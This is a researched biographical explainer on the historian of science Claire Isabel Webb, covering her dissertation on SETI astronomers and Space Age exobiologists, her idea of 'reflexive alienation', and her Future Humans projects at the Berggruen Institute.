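# Claire Isabel Webb, historian of science and director of the Future Humans program

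## Who is Claire Isabel Webb, and how did she reach her present post?

Claire Isabel Webb is a historian and anthropologist of science. She directs Future Humans, a program at the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles in which scientists, artists and philosophers ask how biotechnology, artificial intelligence and space exploration may change what people mean by "life", "mind" and "human". She previously spent several years among astronomers who look for signs of other civilizations. Her doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) covers these astronomers and an earlier generation of scientists who began looking for microbes on other planets in the late 1950s.

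Webb's field is science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people, instruments and institutions make scientific knowledge and technology. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is an unusual subject for STS because scholars have no discovery to trace. SETI astronomers mostly scan the sky for artificial radio signals, and they have yet to find one from another world. Webb asks how scientists design a search for something nobody has detected, and what they have to assume about aliens before they start.

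### Vassar, the SETI Institute and MIT

In her dissertation, *Technologies of Perception* (2020), Webb traces the project to the summer of 2008, when she was an undergraduate at Vassar College and an astronomy intern at the SETI Institute, a research organization in California. The interns stayed in dormitories at Moffett Field, a former naval base beside NASA's Ames Research Center, and traveled north to visit the Allen Telescope Array at Hat Creek. After repeated funding shortages, only 42 of the array's 350 planned radio dishes had been built, but the interns could still point them at a television satellite and follow it across the sky.

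Jill Tarter, who co-founded the SETI Institute in 1984 and helped to design the array, went with them. Webb interviewed Tarter years later, while living in Berkeley for her fieldwork. She also credits Tarter with the first published use, in 2007, of "technosignature", a word used throughout the dissertation to mean a measurable sign of technology made by another intelligence. SETI researchers look for technosignatures, whereas exobiologists look for "biosignatures", measurable signs that a place may harbor life. Exobiology is the Space Age name for the scientific study of possible life beyond Earth.

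Webb graduated cum laude from Vassar in 2010 with a bachelor's degree. Two astronomers there, Debra Elmegreen and Fred Chromey, taught her about galaxies, quasars and observing. Her philosophy adviser, Jennifer Church, introduced her to methods of inquiry that she later combined with science studies. Her training in both subjects was useful later, when she sat in telescope control rooms and asked the people there what they meant by "intelligence".

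In 2012 Webb visited MIT as a prospective student and met David Kaiser, a historian of science and professor of physics. She joined MIT's doctoral program in History, Anthropology, and Science, Technology, and Society (HASTS), and Kaiser supervised her dissertation. Stefan Helmreich, an anthropologist, and Sally Haslanger, a philosopher who also works in women's and gender studies, completed the committee. Haslanger came from outside the program, and Webb thanks her for a more careful way of arguing about gender, race and being. Her influence shows in the dissertation, which draws on feminist theory throughout. Webb submitted it on September 4, 2020.

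### What the grants paid for

Doctoral research of this kind is expensive because it requires both archival work and long stays with the people under study. In her acknowledgements, Webb specifies in unusual detail what each source of funding paid for.

Webb's early support included an MIT fund that sent her to LIGO's gravitational-wave observatory in Washington State and another that let her live in Geneva for preliminary research at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Neither place has a chapter in her dissertation. The Social Science Research Council then gave her a Dissertation Proposal Development Fellowship. According to UC Santa Cruz, which had two students on the same program, it pays for second-year doctoral students to do field research and runs workshops where they review one another's proposals. Webb used the fellowship to refine her prospectus, work in the archives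 of the National Library of Medicine in Maryland, and spend a first summer with Breakthrough Listen, probably in 2016, the year from which she dates her time with the group.

Breakthrough Listen is a privately funded SETI project with a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Andrew Siemion, an astronomer there, welcomed Webb into the lab. Her method was participant observation, in which an anthropologist studies a group by working alongside it for a long time. She learned to help with observations at the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia, tried some Python programming, and had a team member explain how data got from the dish to the disk. She also joined the group for backyard barbecues and beers at the Faculty Club. The astronomers joked that they were the alien society she was studying, so the search could stop.

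A grant from the Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropological research, supported the largest stretch of Webb's fieldwork, immersive participant observation with Breakthrough Listen and the SETI Institute. The foundation approved the grant on April 18, 2017, according to *Claire Webb*, its record of the award. Together with money from the Social Science Research Council, the grant paid for her to visit telescopes in West Virginia and Australia and helped her live in Berkeley. The case for the project was that anthropologists of outer space had already written about biosignatures, but nobody had used participant observation to study technosignatures in much depth.

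In *Technologies of Perception*, an abstract of the project as the foundation funded it, Webb (2017) proposed to trace technical practices across SETI and research on exoplanets, the planets of other stars. In the dissertation, she instead studied SETI alongside the exobiology of the Space Age, which required a historian's sources as well as an anthropologist's.

In the final year of her doctorate, Webb also worked part-time as a research associate with Breakthrough Listen. The job supplemented her funding and put her on the staff of a group she was writing about. Anthropologists often become part of the places they study, and Webb discloses the arrangement. She describes the relationship as a collaboration that she meant to continue.

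For the historical half of her work, Webb held a 2019-2020 fellowship in aerospace history from NASA and the History of Science Society. NASA pays for these awards and three scholarly societies administer them, according to the American Historical Association (2024), one of the three. Time to Eat the Dogs' *Searching for Life Beyond Earth*, a podcast episode from the same period, introduced her as that year's winner. The fellowship let her live in Washington, D.C., and gave her a place at the Kluge Center, the Library of Congress's center for visiting scholars. The pandemic closed the National Archives when she had two months of the fellowship left, and she planned to finish them later. A short-term fellowship at the American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia partly made up for the loss. The society reopened in time for her to use its collections in the last month before she completed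 her degree, and she found material there that she planned to use in the next version of the project.

### The Berggruen Institute and the fellowship

Webb went straight from MIT to the Berggruen Institute, where she still works. Nicolas Berggruen, a philanthropist and investor, founded the institute in 2010 to develop ideas about how political, economic and social institutions should change. It has its headquarters in the Bradbury Building in downtown Los Angeles, runs a center in China, and awards an annual $1 million prize for philosophy and culture. Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the institute, edits its magazine, *Noema*, which publishes essays on philosophy, technology and politics for general readers.

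The Berggruen Institute named Webb one of its fellows for 2020-21. Warp, Weft, and Way's *Position*, a copy of the call for applicants, lists up to ten fellowships that year at the University of Southern California (USC), sponsored jointly by the institute and USC's Center on Science, Technology and Public Life. USC formally launched the center only in December 2020, according to *New research center explores the impact of innovation on society*, from USC Dornsife, the university's college of letters, arts and sciences.

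USC Dornsife's *2020-21 USC Berggruen Fellows* (2023) lists Webb's proposed project as *Biotechnical Beings, Posthuman Others*. She planned to examine whether the way engineers build artificial intelligence conflicts with their stated wish to model and predict biological processes, and how computation could give a machine ethical and moral parameters. The subject was new for Webb, whose dissertation was about imagined minds on other planets, but she proposed to apply the same feminist approach to it.

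The fellowship ran for a second year. The Berggruen Institute's 2021-2022 announcement named Webb and the philosopher Yuk Hui as the two fellows who would "continue and expand" their existing work, and it repeated the description of her AI project almost word for word. USC Dornsife's *2021-22 USC Berggruen Fellows* (2023) instead describes her aim as finishing a book based on her dissertation, and does not mention the AI project. It is hard to tell which of the two took up more of her time. Her later biographies still call the book, now titled *Reflexive Alienation*, a "project".

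### Did she found Future Humans?

Two biographies from organizations outside the Berggruen Institute, the Long Now Foundation's *Claire Isabel Webb* and Gray Area's *Claire Isabel Webb*, call her the "founder and director" of the Future Humans program. They share most of their sentences, so they very likely reproduce one supplied text and count as one source. The institute's own profile, also titled *Claire Isabel Webb*, uses only "directs".

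When Webb arrived, the Berggruen Institute already had a program covering much the same ground as Future Humans, called Transformations of the Human, which began in 2018. Its founding director was Tobias Rees, a scholar whose writing covers the brain, microbes and AI, according to the institute's *Tobias Rees*. Its staff studied how AI and biotechnology unsettle ideas of what a human being is, and placed philosophers and artists in commercial and academic laboratories. Webb's first fellowship project was part of this program.

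The Berggruen Institute then announced that Transformations of the Human had "graduated" and become an independent nonprofit based in Berkeley, with Rees as chief executive. The nonprofit opened its own school on December 1, 2021, and gave each student in the first class $40,000 for a seven-month course in philosophy, art and technology. Rees had taken the program elsewhere with the institute's blessing; the institute had not closed or renamed it.

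The Berggruen Institute listed Transformations of the Human as one of four research themes for its 2021-2022 fellows. Its four themes for 2022-2023 included Future Humans but not Transformations of the Human. "The Planetary" also replaced "Geopolitics and Globalization" that year, so the change was part of a wider rearrangement. At least one staff member seems to have moved from Transformations of the Human to Future Humans. The institute's *Tui Shaub* gives her title as associate director of Future Humans in its heading, above an older paragraph that gives her the same rank at Transformations of the Human.

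The name "Future Humans" was in use before Webb directed the program. A 2020 article on the new fellows in the magazine Flaunt included a captioned photograph of one of them speaking at a "Future Humans" panel in San Francisco.

Neither the notice of the departure nor the 2022-2023 announcement describes one program as the successor to the other. Future Humans was most likely a new program that filled the gap Rees left and took over part of his staff and much of his subject. Webb can fairly be called its founder, though not the founder of the institute's work on the future of the human, which was already about four years old.

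The main question of the Future Humans program was already in place at an event Webb helped to lead while she was still a fellow. In April 2022 the Berggruen Institute and USC held a two-day workshop called *What Will Life Become?*, and Webb moderated its forum. The institute's report on the event lists her as a 2021-2022 fellow. The panels covered the futures of life, mind and outer space, the three subjects her profile now gives for Future Humans. The institute's *Future Humans* places the question in the workshop's title at the center of the program.

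### Her titles since 2022

Webb moved from fellow to staff sometime between that workshop and the following year. She is not on the list of fellows for 2022-2023, and The World Around's *Future Humans Laboratory*, an item about her talk at a 2023 architecture and design summit, describes her as leading the program.

Webb was at first an associate director at the Berggruen Institute, even though she directed its Future Humans program. *Claire Webb*, her speaker page at The World Around, lists her as "associate director of programs" at the institute and as director of Future Humans. The institute's credits for Future Histories, one of the program's projects, list her as project lead and associate director. Its credits for a later project, Future Wunderkammer, list her as director. None of these credits is dated, so the year of her promotion is uncertain, but the order of the titles is fairly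 clear because the biographies that mention Future Wunderkammer all use the higher one.

She is also an associate editor of *Noema*. Noema's *Claire Isabel Webb* lists essays by her from February 2021 and March 2022, so she was writing for the magazine while still a fellow. The editorship may come with the program, since Shaub has held the same two titles.

She has no university post on public record since the USC fellowship. In mid-2026 the Berggruen Institute still listed her as director of Future Humans. On March 3 of that year, it released an episode of its podcast, *Futurology*, in which she and the neuroscientist Christof Koch discussed how one might build a meter for consciousness.

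## What did her research on the search for alien life argue?

Webb argues that scientists who look for life beyond Earth must decide beforehand what they expect to find, and that they base those expectations on human experience. *Technologies of Perception* follows two groups who did this with different instruments. The exobiologists, civilian scientists involved in NASA's early biology programs from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, used cameras and spectroscopes to look for places where microbes might live. The radio astronomers of Breakthrough Listen describe their work as listening.

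She studied the exobiologists through memos, letters and committee reports, many of them in the papers of the microbiologist Joshua Lederberg. Her work on the astronomers relied on about four years of fieldwork, including most of 2018 in the Berkeley lab.

Both groups had the same problem. In an ordinary laboratory, scientists gradually define a vague object, then use what they know about it to design the next experiment. SETI astronomers have never detected a signal that could help them tune their search. Webb calls this kind of search an "experiment of anticipation", which scientists design around an object nobody has detected. They can improve their instruments for decades without learning whether they are looking for the right thing.

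### Planets as islands

In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Lederberg was in Calcutta visiting the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. During a lunar eclipse, the two men wondered whether the Soviets might show off by exploding a nuclear bomb on the Moon. They roughly calculated that people on Earth would be able to see the explosion. Lederberg resolved to protect the Moon and planets for science, and he soon led a group that advised on the biology of space missions.

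His main worry was contamination. He thought natural selection might be the only universal principle in biology, but biologists had just one planet on which to test that idea. A single bacterium on a badly cleaned spacecraft could ruin Mars as a second place to test it. His group pressed NASA to sterilize its probes, and a 1964 conference discussed the opposite danger, that a returning spacecraft might bring something harmful to Earth.

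Webb sees in this an old way of thinking about islands. Naturalists after Darwin treated islands as natural laboratories that were small, closed and easily disturbed, while European empires treated them as stepping stones and land to claim. She uses the term "gaze-scaling" for how exobiologists applied such ideas to whole planets, helped by pictures that let them shift their attention between a patch of ground, a planet and the cosmos. For example, after Mariner 9 reached Mars in 1971 and took 7,329 photographs, staff at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory glued 1,500 images onto globes so that a person could see single canyons and the entire planet together.

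Webb finds a wish both to protect and to possess in the same circle of people. Carl Sagan, who campaigned against contamination, suggested in 1959 that humans might one day seed Venus with microbes to change its environment for their own use. In a 1960 memo to Lederberg, the geneticist Norman Horowitz compared the risk of alien germs to the syphilis that he said Columbus's voyage had brought to Europe. Horowitz argued that Europeans would have let Columbus sail anyway if they had known what they stood to gain. Webb notes that he left out the diseases that Europeans carried to Native peoples.

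Webb has good evidence for this double attitude but weaker evidence for the island metaphor. The word "island" comes mostly from the astronaut Frank Borman, speaking in a 2018 documentary, and Oran Nicks, a NASA administrator who called a 1970 book *This Island Earth*. The exobiologists she quotes write about voyages of discovery, Darwin and "virgin" surfaces, which Webb herself connects to islands. Scientists also had a reason to sterilize probes without any metaphor, since microbes multiply. Gaze-scaling is more useful for explaining why scientists who wanted to keep Mars untouched also expected people to exploit it later.

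### Listening for a signal

Visitors to an open day at the Berkeley lab in 2018 brought up *Contact*, the 1997 film in which an astronomer hears an alien transmission through her headphones. The Breakthrough Listen team explained that nobody there spends the day listening. Computers sort the data, mostly after the observation ends.

Sound still mattered at the Parkes telescope in Australia, which Webb sometimes operated from Baltimore. A program on her laptop played Australian bird calls to report the telescope's status. A whipbird meant that it had finished with a target, and a cockatoo meant an error. Webb once ran from the shower when she heard the cockatoo. Jane Kaczmarek, an astronomer who spent more than two years at Parkes, told Webb that she still frets when she hears a cockatoo in the woods. Webb uses the story to show expectation turning into habit, though it is about how observers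 acquire a skill and has little to do with aliens.

She then extends the idea of "listening" to include the software. The Green Bank Telescope produces about 75 terabytes of data per hour of Breakthrough Listen observing. The team keeps roughly 3 percent of that in compressed files and deletes most of the rest, so someone has to decide in advance what a signal could look like.

One of the programs that embody such decisions is TurboSETI, which Emilio Enríquez developed while finishing his doctorate. It looks for narrowband signals, which pack their power into a few hertz, whereas natural sources spread theirs more widely. The telescope points at a star and then slightly away from it, and repeats this twice more. TurboSETI flags a signal for review if it passes three tests:

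- **Strength.** By default, the signal must be at least ten times as strong as the surrounding noise.
- **Drift.** Its frequency must change over time. A siren drops in pitch as an ambulance passes, and radio waves shift in a similar way when the transmitter and the receiver move relative to each other. Because the Earth turns, a signal from space should slide slowly in frequency, while one from a nearby cellphone should not.
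- **Position.** The signal must appear when the telescope points at the star and vanish when it points away.

The Earth's rotation alone makes a signal near 1.4 gigahertz drift by up to about a tenth of a hertz per second. At that rate, the signal would cross into a new channel roughly every half minute in the team's finest frequency data, where each channel is about 3 hertz wide. When the team pointed the Green Bank Telescope at the Voyager 1 spacecraft on December 30, 2015, the probe's transmitter showed up as a bright, narrow line.

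Every search setting excludes some possible senders. A signal eight times as strong as the noise fails the first test. A very short signal is even harder to detect, because the data with the finest frequency resolution combine 18 seconds at a time. Matt Lebofsky, who manages the team's data, told Webb that a 15-second signal would keep about 83 percent of its power in such a bin. By the same arithmetic, a half-second pulse would keep less than 3 percent and disappear. Team members told her that some of their choices were "somewhat arbitrary" and even "intuitive".

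Webb concludes that the software contains a theory of what the sender wants. She draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people predict the behavior of a person, or even a thermostat, by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Jill Tarter reasons this way when she writes that a civilization trying to be found would make a signal that nature could not.

This fits a deliberate beacon well, but not everything TurboSETI can detect. A powerful radar on another planet would also pass the tests, even if its operators had no idea that humans existed. Astronomers also use the threshold of ten to avoid too many false alarms. Webb replies that even stray transmissions come from somebody who meant to send something somewhere, but that is a much weaker claim than saying that the sender wants our attention.

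Her case is stronger for a second program, SPANDAK, which the team's Vishal Gajjar worked on. Gas between the stars slows low radio frequencies more than high ones, so the high frequencies in a natural burst reach Earth first. SPANDAK can look for bursts whose low frequencies arrive first, which the team believes a sender would have to arrange on purpose.

### Sofia Sheikh's search

The clearest example in the dissertation is KIC 8462852, known as Tabby's Star after the astronomer Tabetha Boyajian. Volunteers checking data from the Kepler space telescope noticed that the star dimmed at irregular intervals, once by about 20 percent. Boyajian and her colleagues could not explain the dimming with comets, starspots or orbiting planets. Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, and his colleagues pointed out that a swarm of artificial structures around the star would match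 the pattern.

Breakthrough Listen normally observes a target for no more than thirty minutes, but it observed this star for 25 hours at Green Bank and kept all 600 terabytes of raw data. Astronomers now mostly attribute the star's dimming to dust, but Sofia Sheikh, a doctoral student at Penn State, saw a use for the unusual archive.

Sheikh knows how the Earth rotates and orbits, so she can calculate and subtract the drift that these motions add to a signal. An alien transmitter would also sit on a moving planet, and its operators could subtract their own planet's drift before sending. If both sides do this, the signal stays at one frequency for the whole observation. Sheikh would not confuse it with a cellphone signal, because in the uncorrected data it would drift by exactly the amount that the Earth's motion adds.

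Under this scheme, a sender can correct for its motion toward only one destination at a time, so the signal would have to be meant for Earth. Tabby's Star is about 1,400 light-years away, so the senders would have aimed at us fourteen centuries ago, long before anyone here had a radio telescope. Sheikh suggested to Webb that the senders might have detected signs of life or pollution in our atmosphere and bet that someone here would eventually be able to receive a signal.

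Webb offers Roman silver smelting around the year 600 as a possible clue, but that is too late. Aliens who transmitted at about that time would have seen the Earth as it was 1,400 years earlier, around 800 BC, so their bet would have been even bolder than she supposes.

Webb reads the search as a chain of expectations in which humans hope that aliens hoped that humans would make the matching correction. She calls imagining how unknown others would imagine us "reflexive alienation". Game theorists would call this a focal point, a choice that two parties who cannot communicate both make because each expects the other to make it. Andrew Siemion of Breakthrough Listen applied the same logic to timing. If astronomers everywhere notice the star's dips, a dip is a good time both to send a signal and to look for one.

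The method depends on guessing what aliens would guess, because Sheikh would otherwise have no reason to look for a signal with zero drift. But she described the search to Webb as an "observation of opportunity", a chance to try out new code on data the team already had, and did not present it as a forecast.

### Artifacts, animals and angels

Webb noticed that SETI scientists seldom use the word "alien" and dislike guessing what one would be like. She finds that when they do guess, they compare it with an artifact, an animal or an angel. She relates this order to the "Great Chain of Being", an old European ranking of everything that exists, from stones through animals and humans to angels and God.

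Tabby's Star is her main example of the artifact. Steve Croft, an astronomer at Breakthrough Listen, gave her another when he compared an alien signal to Stonehenge. He said a walker who comes across the stones can tell that somebody built them, but not why.

Croft also supplied most of the animal comparisons. His dog knows that he opens the door but not who hung it, and he expects humans to understand an alien signal about as well. On another occasion, he watched ants in a sidewalk and remarked that aliens might see us as we see ants, ignoring us until we get into the sugar. Webb discusses this joke alongside work by the historian Clapperton Mavhunga, who showed how the white government of Rhodesia classed Black Africans as vermin to justify killing them. She wants astronomers who borrow a scale running from pests to superior beings to know its history among humans.

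The image of aliens as angels comes from the belief that anyone we hear from will be ahead of us. In her abstract, Webb describes the alien that astronomers imagine as "more benevolent, wiser, and technologically superior". The argument for technological superiority is that humans have had radio for little more than a century, so a civilization picked at random from those with radio would probably have had it for longer. Tarter adds that finding such a civilization would show that a technological species can survive for a long time, which she finds hopeful. She has also told Webb that aliens will have outgrown war, but that does not follow from their age, since a species might last by defeating its rivals.

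Much of this chapter depends on Croft, whom Webb calls its star, and she prompted some of the speculation herself. She organized and moderated the Making Contact workshops, which brought social scientists together with the Breakthrough Listen team at Berkeley in 2018 and 2019. At the second workshop, she asked how thinking about nonhuman others might broaden SETI and brought up Croft's ants. He responded that people who send messages into space might be like ants moving into his house. The workshops are good evidence of what astronomers will say when an anthropologist asks, but weaker evidence that such speculation guides the design of a search.

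### Objections

Tarter defends SETI against the charge that it looks for copies of ourselves. "We are using radio technology as a proxy for intelligence," she told Webb. On this view, astronomers can search for transmitters that their equipment can detect without having a theory of alien minds. In 2018 Tarter proposed renaming the field as a search for technosignatures.

Her defense works for the telescope, which responds to radio waves from any source, but less well for the choice of wavelength. In the 1959 paper that began modern SETI, the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison recommended 21 centimeters, a wavelength at which hydrogen emits, because every observer in the universe "must" know it. They assumed that aliens would study hydrogen, find it as important as physicists do and choose their wavelength accordingly.

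Sally Haslanger, the philosopher on Webb's committee, also questioned the proxy, asking whether a signal would count if it came from machines that nobody had designed. Webb answered that the astronomers might not mind, and noted Gajjar's speculation that the first aliens we detect could be artificial intelligences.

In a footnote, Webb mentions a technical objection from a 2004 paper by Michael Lachmann, M. E. J. Newman and Cristopher Moore. An efficient code removes every pattern, because a pattern lets the receiver predict part of the message and so wastes capacity. The result looks random to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it. The three researchers showed that the most efficient possible radio message would resemble the glow of a warm object. Astronomers could therefore record an advanced civilization's ordinary communications and mistake them for noise.

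This problem is serious for eavesdropping but less so for beacons. The sender of a beacon gives up efficiency to make the signal stand out, and in the extreme case the signal conveys only that somebody is there. Tarter calls such a signal a "cosmic dial tone". The objection therefore makes astronomers rely more on the assumption Webb identified, that the sender wants strangers to notice.

Webb writes that scientists inevitably fall back on human models because they have only one inhabited planet to study, and that imagining an alien's point of view leads back to earthly ideas. She does not claim that anyone could do better. This concession makes her argument fairer to the astronomers but harder to test, because any search that people could design would confirm it. The details of her argument have practical value because a team that has listed the assumptions in its software can change them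 one at a time, as Breakthrough Listen did when it added SPANDAK to its narrowband searches.

She also asks which humans serve as the model. The plaques that NASA attached to two Pioneer probes in the early 1970s show a naked man and woman, and NASA had a line removed from the drawing of the woman's genitals. Webb reads the image, which was meant to represent the whole species, as a record of American ideas about sex and race at the time. She connects it to the makeup of the field, whose members have mostly been white, male and educated in the West.

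### From astronomers to an artist

In 2023 Webb applied reflexive alienation to art in an essay for the catalog of an exhibition by the sculptor Dario Robleto at Northwestern University's Block Museum. The essay, available online as the Berggruen Institute's *Reflexive Alienation*, starts with the Golden Records, the discs of sounds and images that the two Voyager probes have carried since 1977. Frank Drake, who worked on the records, had told her of a worry that illustrates her idea: aliens who saw the photograph of an Olympic hurdler might conclude that humans could fly.

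Webb contrasts SETI scientists, who expect to share technology with aliens, with Robleto, who hopes to share feelings. His *Small Crafts on Sisyphean Seas* is a cabinet of gifts for aliens, including polished nautilus shells. In his *American Seabed*, butterflies perch on the fossilized ear bones of whales. Robleto asks whether empathy and love might be as universal as mathematics. Webb does not try to answer that question, and astronomy cannot yet answer it.

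In the essay, Webb broadens the concept to cover artists as well as scientists, and sums it up as "navel-gazing by stargazing". She says that people come to see themselves more clearly by building experiments that make others more likely to discover them. That describes the Golden Records and Robleto's gifts better than Breakthrough Listen, which only listens for signals. The astronomers in her dissertation imagine being noticed, but their telescopes do nothing to make that happen, and Croft told her workshop that he was not much in favor of sending messages. In her planned book of the same name, Webb will have to decide whether one term can cover both sending and listening.

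## What has she done with the Future Humans program?

In her dissertation, Webb studied scientists who imagine life that nobody has found. At Future Humans she asks scientists, artists and novelists to imagine such life, and she often joins in. The program's guiding question is "What will life become?", and its three subjects are life, mind and outer space. The Berggruen Institute says the question matters now because biotechnologists edit cells, interfaces connect brains to computers, and machines learn to respond to human emotions. Another of the program's questions is how people might rethink politics, laboratories and the economy to take account of other species and new intelligences.

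### From a conference to a cabinet of curiosities

The question was also the title of the April 2022 conference whose forum Webb moderated. The architect Liam Young opened it with a performance set in a future where ten billion people have stopped sprawling across the planet and celebrate the return of wilderness. According to the Berggruen Institute, the NASA astrobiologist Lynn Rothschild described how synthetic biology helps scientists imagine strange organisms beyond Earth. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute and Benjamin Bratton of the University of California, San Diego, debated the promise and dangers of AI.

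The institute also commissioned three artworks and invited 100 guests to see them in the Bradbury Building. Sougwen Chung drew alongside a group of robots, Nancy Baker Cahill filled the atrium with a digital figure that blended human, machine and microbes, and the vocalist Reeps100 showed how he trains his voice with AI. At the end, participants wrote letters to the year 2049. One participant asked her children to "please read fiction, touch the grass, kiss the head of your sleeping baby". The institute plans to return the letters to their writers in 2049.

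The exercise later became an exhibit in Future Wunderkammer, a website that the Berggruen Institute credits Webb with creating and editing. A Wunderkammer was a European cabinet of curiosities, and the site displays "relics" from imagined futures. Its guide is a fictional archivist called Diotima. In *Letter to 2049*, Diotima invites visitors to write to their future selves and promises them a reply. She explains the date by referring to *Blade Runner*, which Ridley Scott filmed partly in the Bradbury Building and whose sequel is set in 2049.

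Webb explains the choice of a cabinet in her introductory essay, *What is a Wunderkammer?* Collectors gathered ostrich eggs, supposed unicorn horns, astrolabes and mechanical ducks, and scholars used such collections to work out what was natural, artificial or miraculous. Webb thinks that lifelike robots and programmable organisms give people a reason to sort out those categories again. She wants to revive the wonder of the old collections, though she notes that they also displayed wealth and power, and that churches competed for saints' relics after the sack of Constantinople in 1204.

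She writes that the collection is meant to "inspire the generation of new forms of life". The institute's *Future Wunderkammer* also gives the more modest aim of making visitors reconsider how they define and value life now. A visitor could welcome this second aim without wanting anyone to create new organisms. Webb's essay does not discuss which new forms of life would be desirable.

### The Eon Ark

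One of the site's relics, *Eon Ark*, is a time capsule for personalities. Webb created it with Sounds Fun, an advertising agency that specializes in new technology, and the catalog dates it to July 12, 2024.

The visitor first answers personal questions adapted from a parlor game that the novelist Marcel Proust made popular, in which players named their greatest fear or idea of perfect happiness. Webb and Sounds Fun changed the questions so that visitors also think about their relationship with AI. A large language model, a program that learns to predict text, then uses the visitor's vocabulary, phrasing, grammar and punctuation to create an imitation of them, which the site calls a "personhood". Afterward, visitors can talk with their own imitation or another visitor's.

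Webb and Sounds Fun describe storing the prompts, the instructions that tell the model whom to imitate, in a very durable glass. They expect it to last for thousands of years, but their target is a billion years. They therefore ask whoever finds the ark to copy the data and pass it on. They make this request in English, Arabic, Chinese, pictograms, binary code and quipu, the Inca system of recording numbers on knotted cords.

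The method cannot support Webb and Sounds Fun's description of the contents as "a replica of your consciousness". A model given a few of someone's answers can copy how they write, but that is not evidence that it has copied their experience. The prompt also needs a model to run it, so people who found the glass intact and could read every word might still be unable to start a conversation. Webb and Sounds Fun foresee that the technology may become obscure, and they rely on each generation to keep it in use.

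Their other description of the ark, "a purposeful meditation", makes more sense. Visitors have to decide what a stranger in the far future should know about them. This applies Webb's idea of reflexive alienation to individuals, with future humans taking the place of aliens.

Future Humans has also produced three short books of essays called Future Wunderkammer. Webb contributed to the second. The institute's *Future Wunderkammer vol. 2* describes it as a study of how vast scales of time and space shape human thought. Its other contributors include the philosopher Rosi Braidotti and the novelist Ken Liu.

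### Invented histories and invented planets

The institute uses the name "Life, Otherwise" in two ways. In Webb's profile, it refers to an imaginary planetary system. The institute's *Life, Otherwise* describes a larger project with two chapters: Future Histories, a collection of alternative pasts and possible futures, and Proxima Kósmos, the planetary system in Webb's profile.

Webb led Future Histories, a set of five pieces mostly by academics who do not normally write fiction. The institute's *Future Histories of Life, Otherwise* lists all five. The historian Asif Siddiqi imagined a Soviet future in space that never happened. Gerardo Aldana, a professor of Chicana and Chicano studies, explored alien contact through Mayan cosmologies. The anthropologists Dana Burton and Valerie Olson questioned the axioms of modern biology from the viewpoint of ancient Mars. The bioethicist Evie Kendal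 used invented online platforms to write about artificial wombs in space and the politics of reproductive rights.

Webb wrote the fifth piece, "Empire of the Dandelion", with the space historian Lois Rosson. It treats commercial space companies as members of an ecosystem and examines their drive to extract resources. Webb had already found the wish to possess other planets among Space Age exobiologists. Each piece in the collection has a commentary in which the writers separate fact from invention.

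For the institute's *Proxima Kósmos* project, Webb worked with scientists, designers and science-fiction writers on nine imaginary planets. The project lists seven principal investigators, including planetary scientist Sara Seager of MIT, chemist Lee Cronin of the University of Glasgow, and Sara Walker of Arizona State University. Visitors to the website can move across the planets' surfaces, read about the science and watch films. Caroline Yoachim and S. B. Divya wrote stories set on the planets.

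According to MIT News, which summarizes a Forbes article by Leslie Katz, Webb worked with Seager and the MIT researcher Iaroslav Iakubivskyi to design one of the planets, Phainoterra, where life has a biochemistry based on sulfuric acid. They checked the design against known physical principles.

Scientists have only life on Earth to study, so designing an organism that lives in acid forces them to say which features of life they consider essential. The check against physics is weak, though, because a planet can obey every known law and still never exist, and a plausible chemistry does not show that life could start there.

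On March 1, 2025, Webb led the lecture at the project's public debut, at an open house for the Getty's PST program. The Berggruen Institute announcement *Proxima Kósmos Science Convening* (2025) also lists her as leader of an online session on May 6, with Seager and Cronin among the presenters.

A free, party-like evening in Brooklyn on October 13 opened with an hour of lectures by Webb, the science fiction writer Mary Robinette Kowal, the planetary scientist Estelle Janin and the designer Shane Griffin, according to the program in Kowal's *Journey to Alien Worlds* (2025). The artist Saya Woolfalk then invited the audience to make art about beings that might emerge in other worlds, inspired partly by the nearby Gowanus Canal. The evening also included edible "alien landscapes" by a chef, performers roaming the room as alien creatures, new short films and a live score.

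### Vaster than Empires

Vaster than Empires is a writing workshop named after a 1971 story by Ursula K. Le Guin in which a human crew meets an intelligence the size of a planet. Webb is on its editorial team with the Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan, Ken Liu and Theo Downes-Le Guin, Le Guin's literary executor, according to the institute's *Vaster Than Empires*.

The first workshop, probably in 2023, was about collective intelligence. Participants explored science-fiction film in Los Angeles, then went to Topanga Canyon to write. The institute's *Vaster Than Empires I* counts twelve invited writers but names thirteen people, including Cronin and Walker, who later designed planets for Proxima Kósmos. The second workshop was in Rome, on the theme "The Eternal and the Ephemeral".

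For *Vaster Than Empires III* (2025), the institute invited screenwriters to apply for a seven-day retreat in Southern California that July, with a visit to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The institute planned to show the resulting projects to production companies and fund some through its own Studio B. It is unclear whether any have gone into production.

The institute also commissioned an anthology of original stories through Future Humans and named it after the workshop. Its subtitle repeats the theme of the Rome workshop. Jonathan Strahan edited the book, and Penguin Random House's *Vaster than Empires* lists Adrian Tchaikovsky, Wole Talabi and Aliette de Bodard among the contributors. Penguin Australia's *Vaster than Empires* (2026) lists the MIT Press imprint and an Australian publication date of November 24, 2026.

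### The consciousness workshop

According to Webb's biographies at Gray Area and the Long Now Foundation, she has convened a Berggruen Institute workshop on the philosophy and future of consciousness since 2023. However, the institute's *Consciousness Convening* (2026) describes an August 2026 gathering as the second year of its inquiry in Venice, after a first in 2025. Most likely, the workshop began elsewhere and moved to Venice in 2025, but the only evidence for the earlier start is one sentence that the two biographies share. The institute's account of the 2026 gathering names Webb only in a photo caption, next to Liu, and does not describe her role.

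Twenty scholars and practitioners attended the gathering at the Casa dei Tre Oci from August 2 to 8. The first Venice meeting had covered neuroscience, philosophy of mind, physics, AI and the arts. In 2026 the institute added Buddhist philosophy, Vedānta, Daoism, Islamic and Christian philosophy, ancient Greek thought and ancient Egyptian ideas of the soul. Participants included the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Karl Friston, the physicist Carlo Rovelli, and Swami Medhananda, a monk of the Ramakrishna Order. Lectures and paired dialogues alternated with artistic practice and meditation.

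Participants asked whether matter produces consciousness or consciousness is fundamental to reality, and whether the self is real, constructed or an illusion. They also asked what science can learn about inner experience by observing from outside, what counts as evidence, and whether they all meant the same thing by "consciousness".

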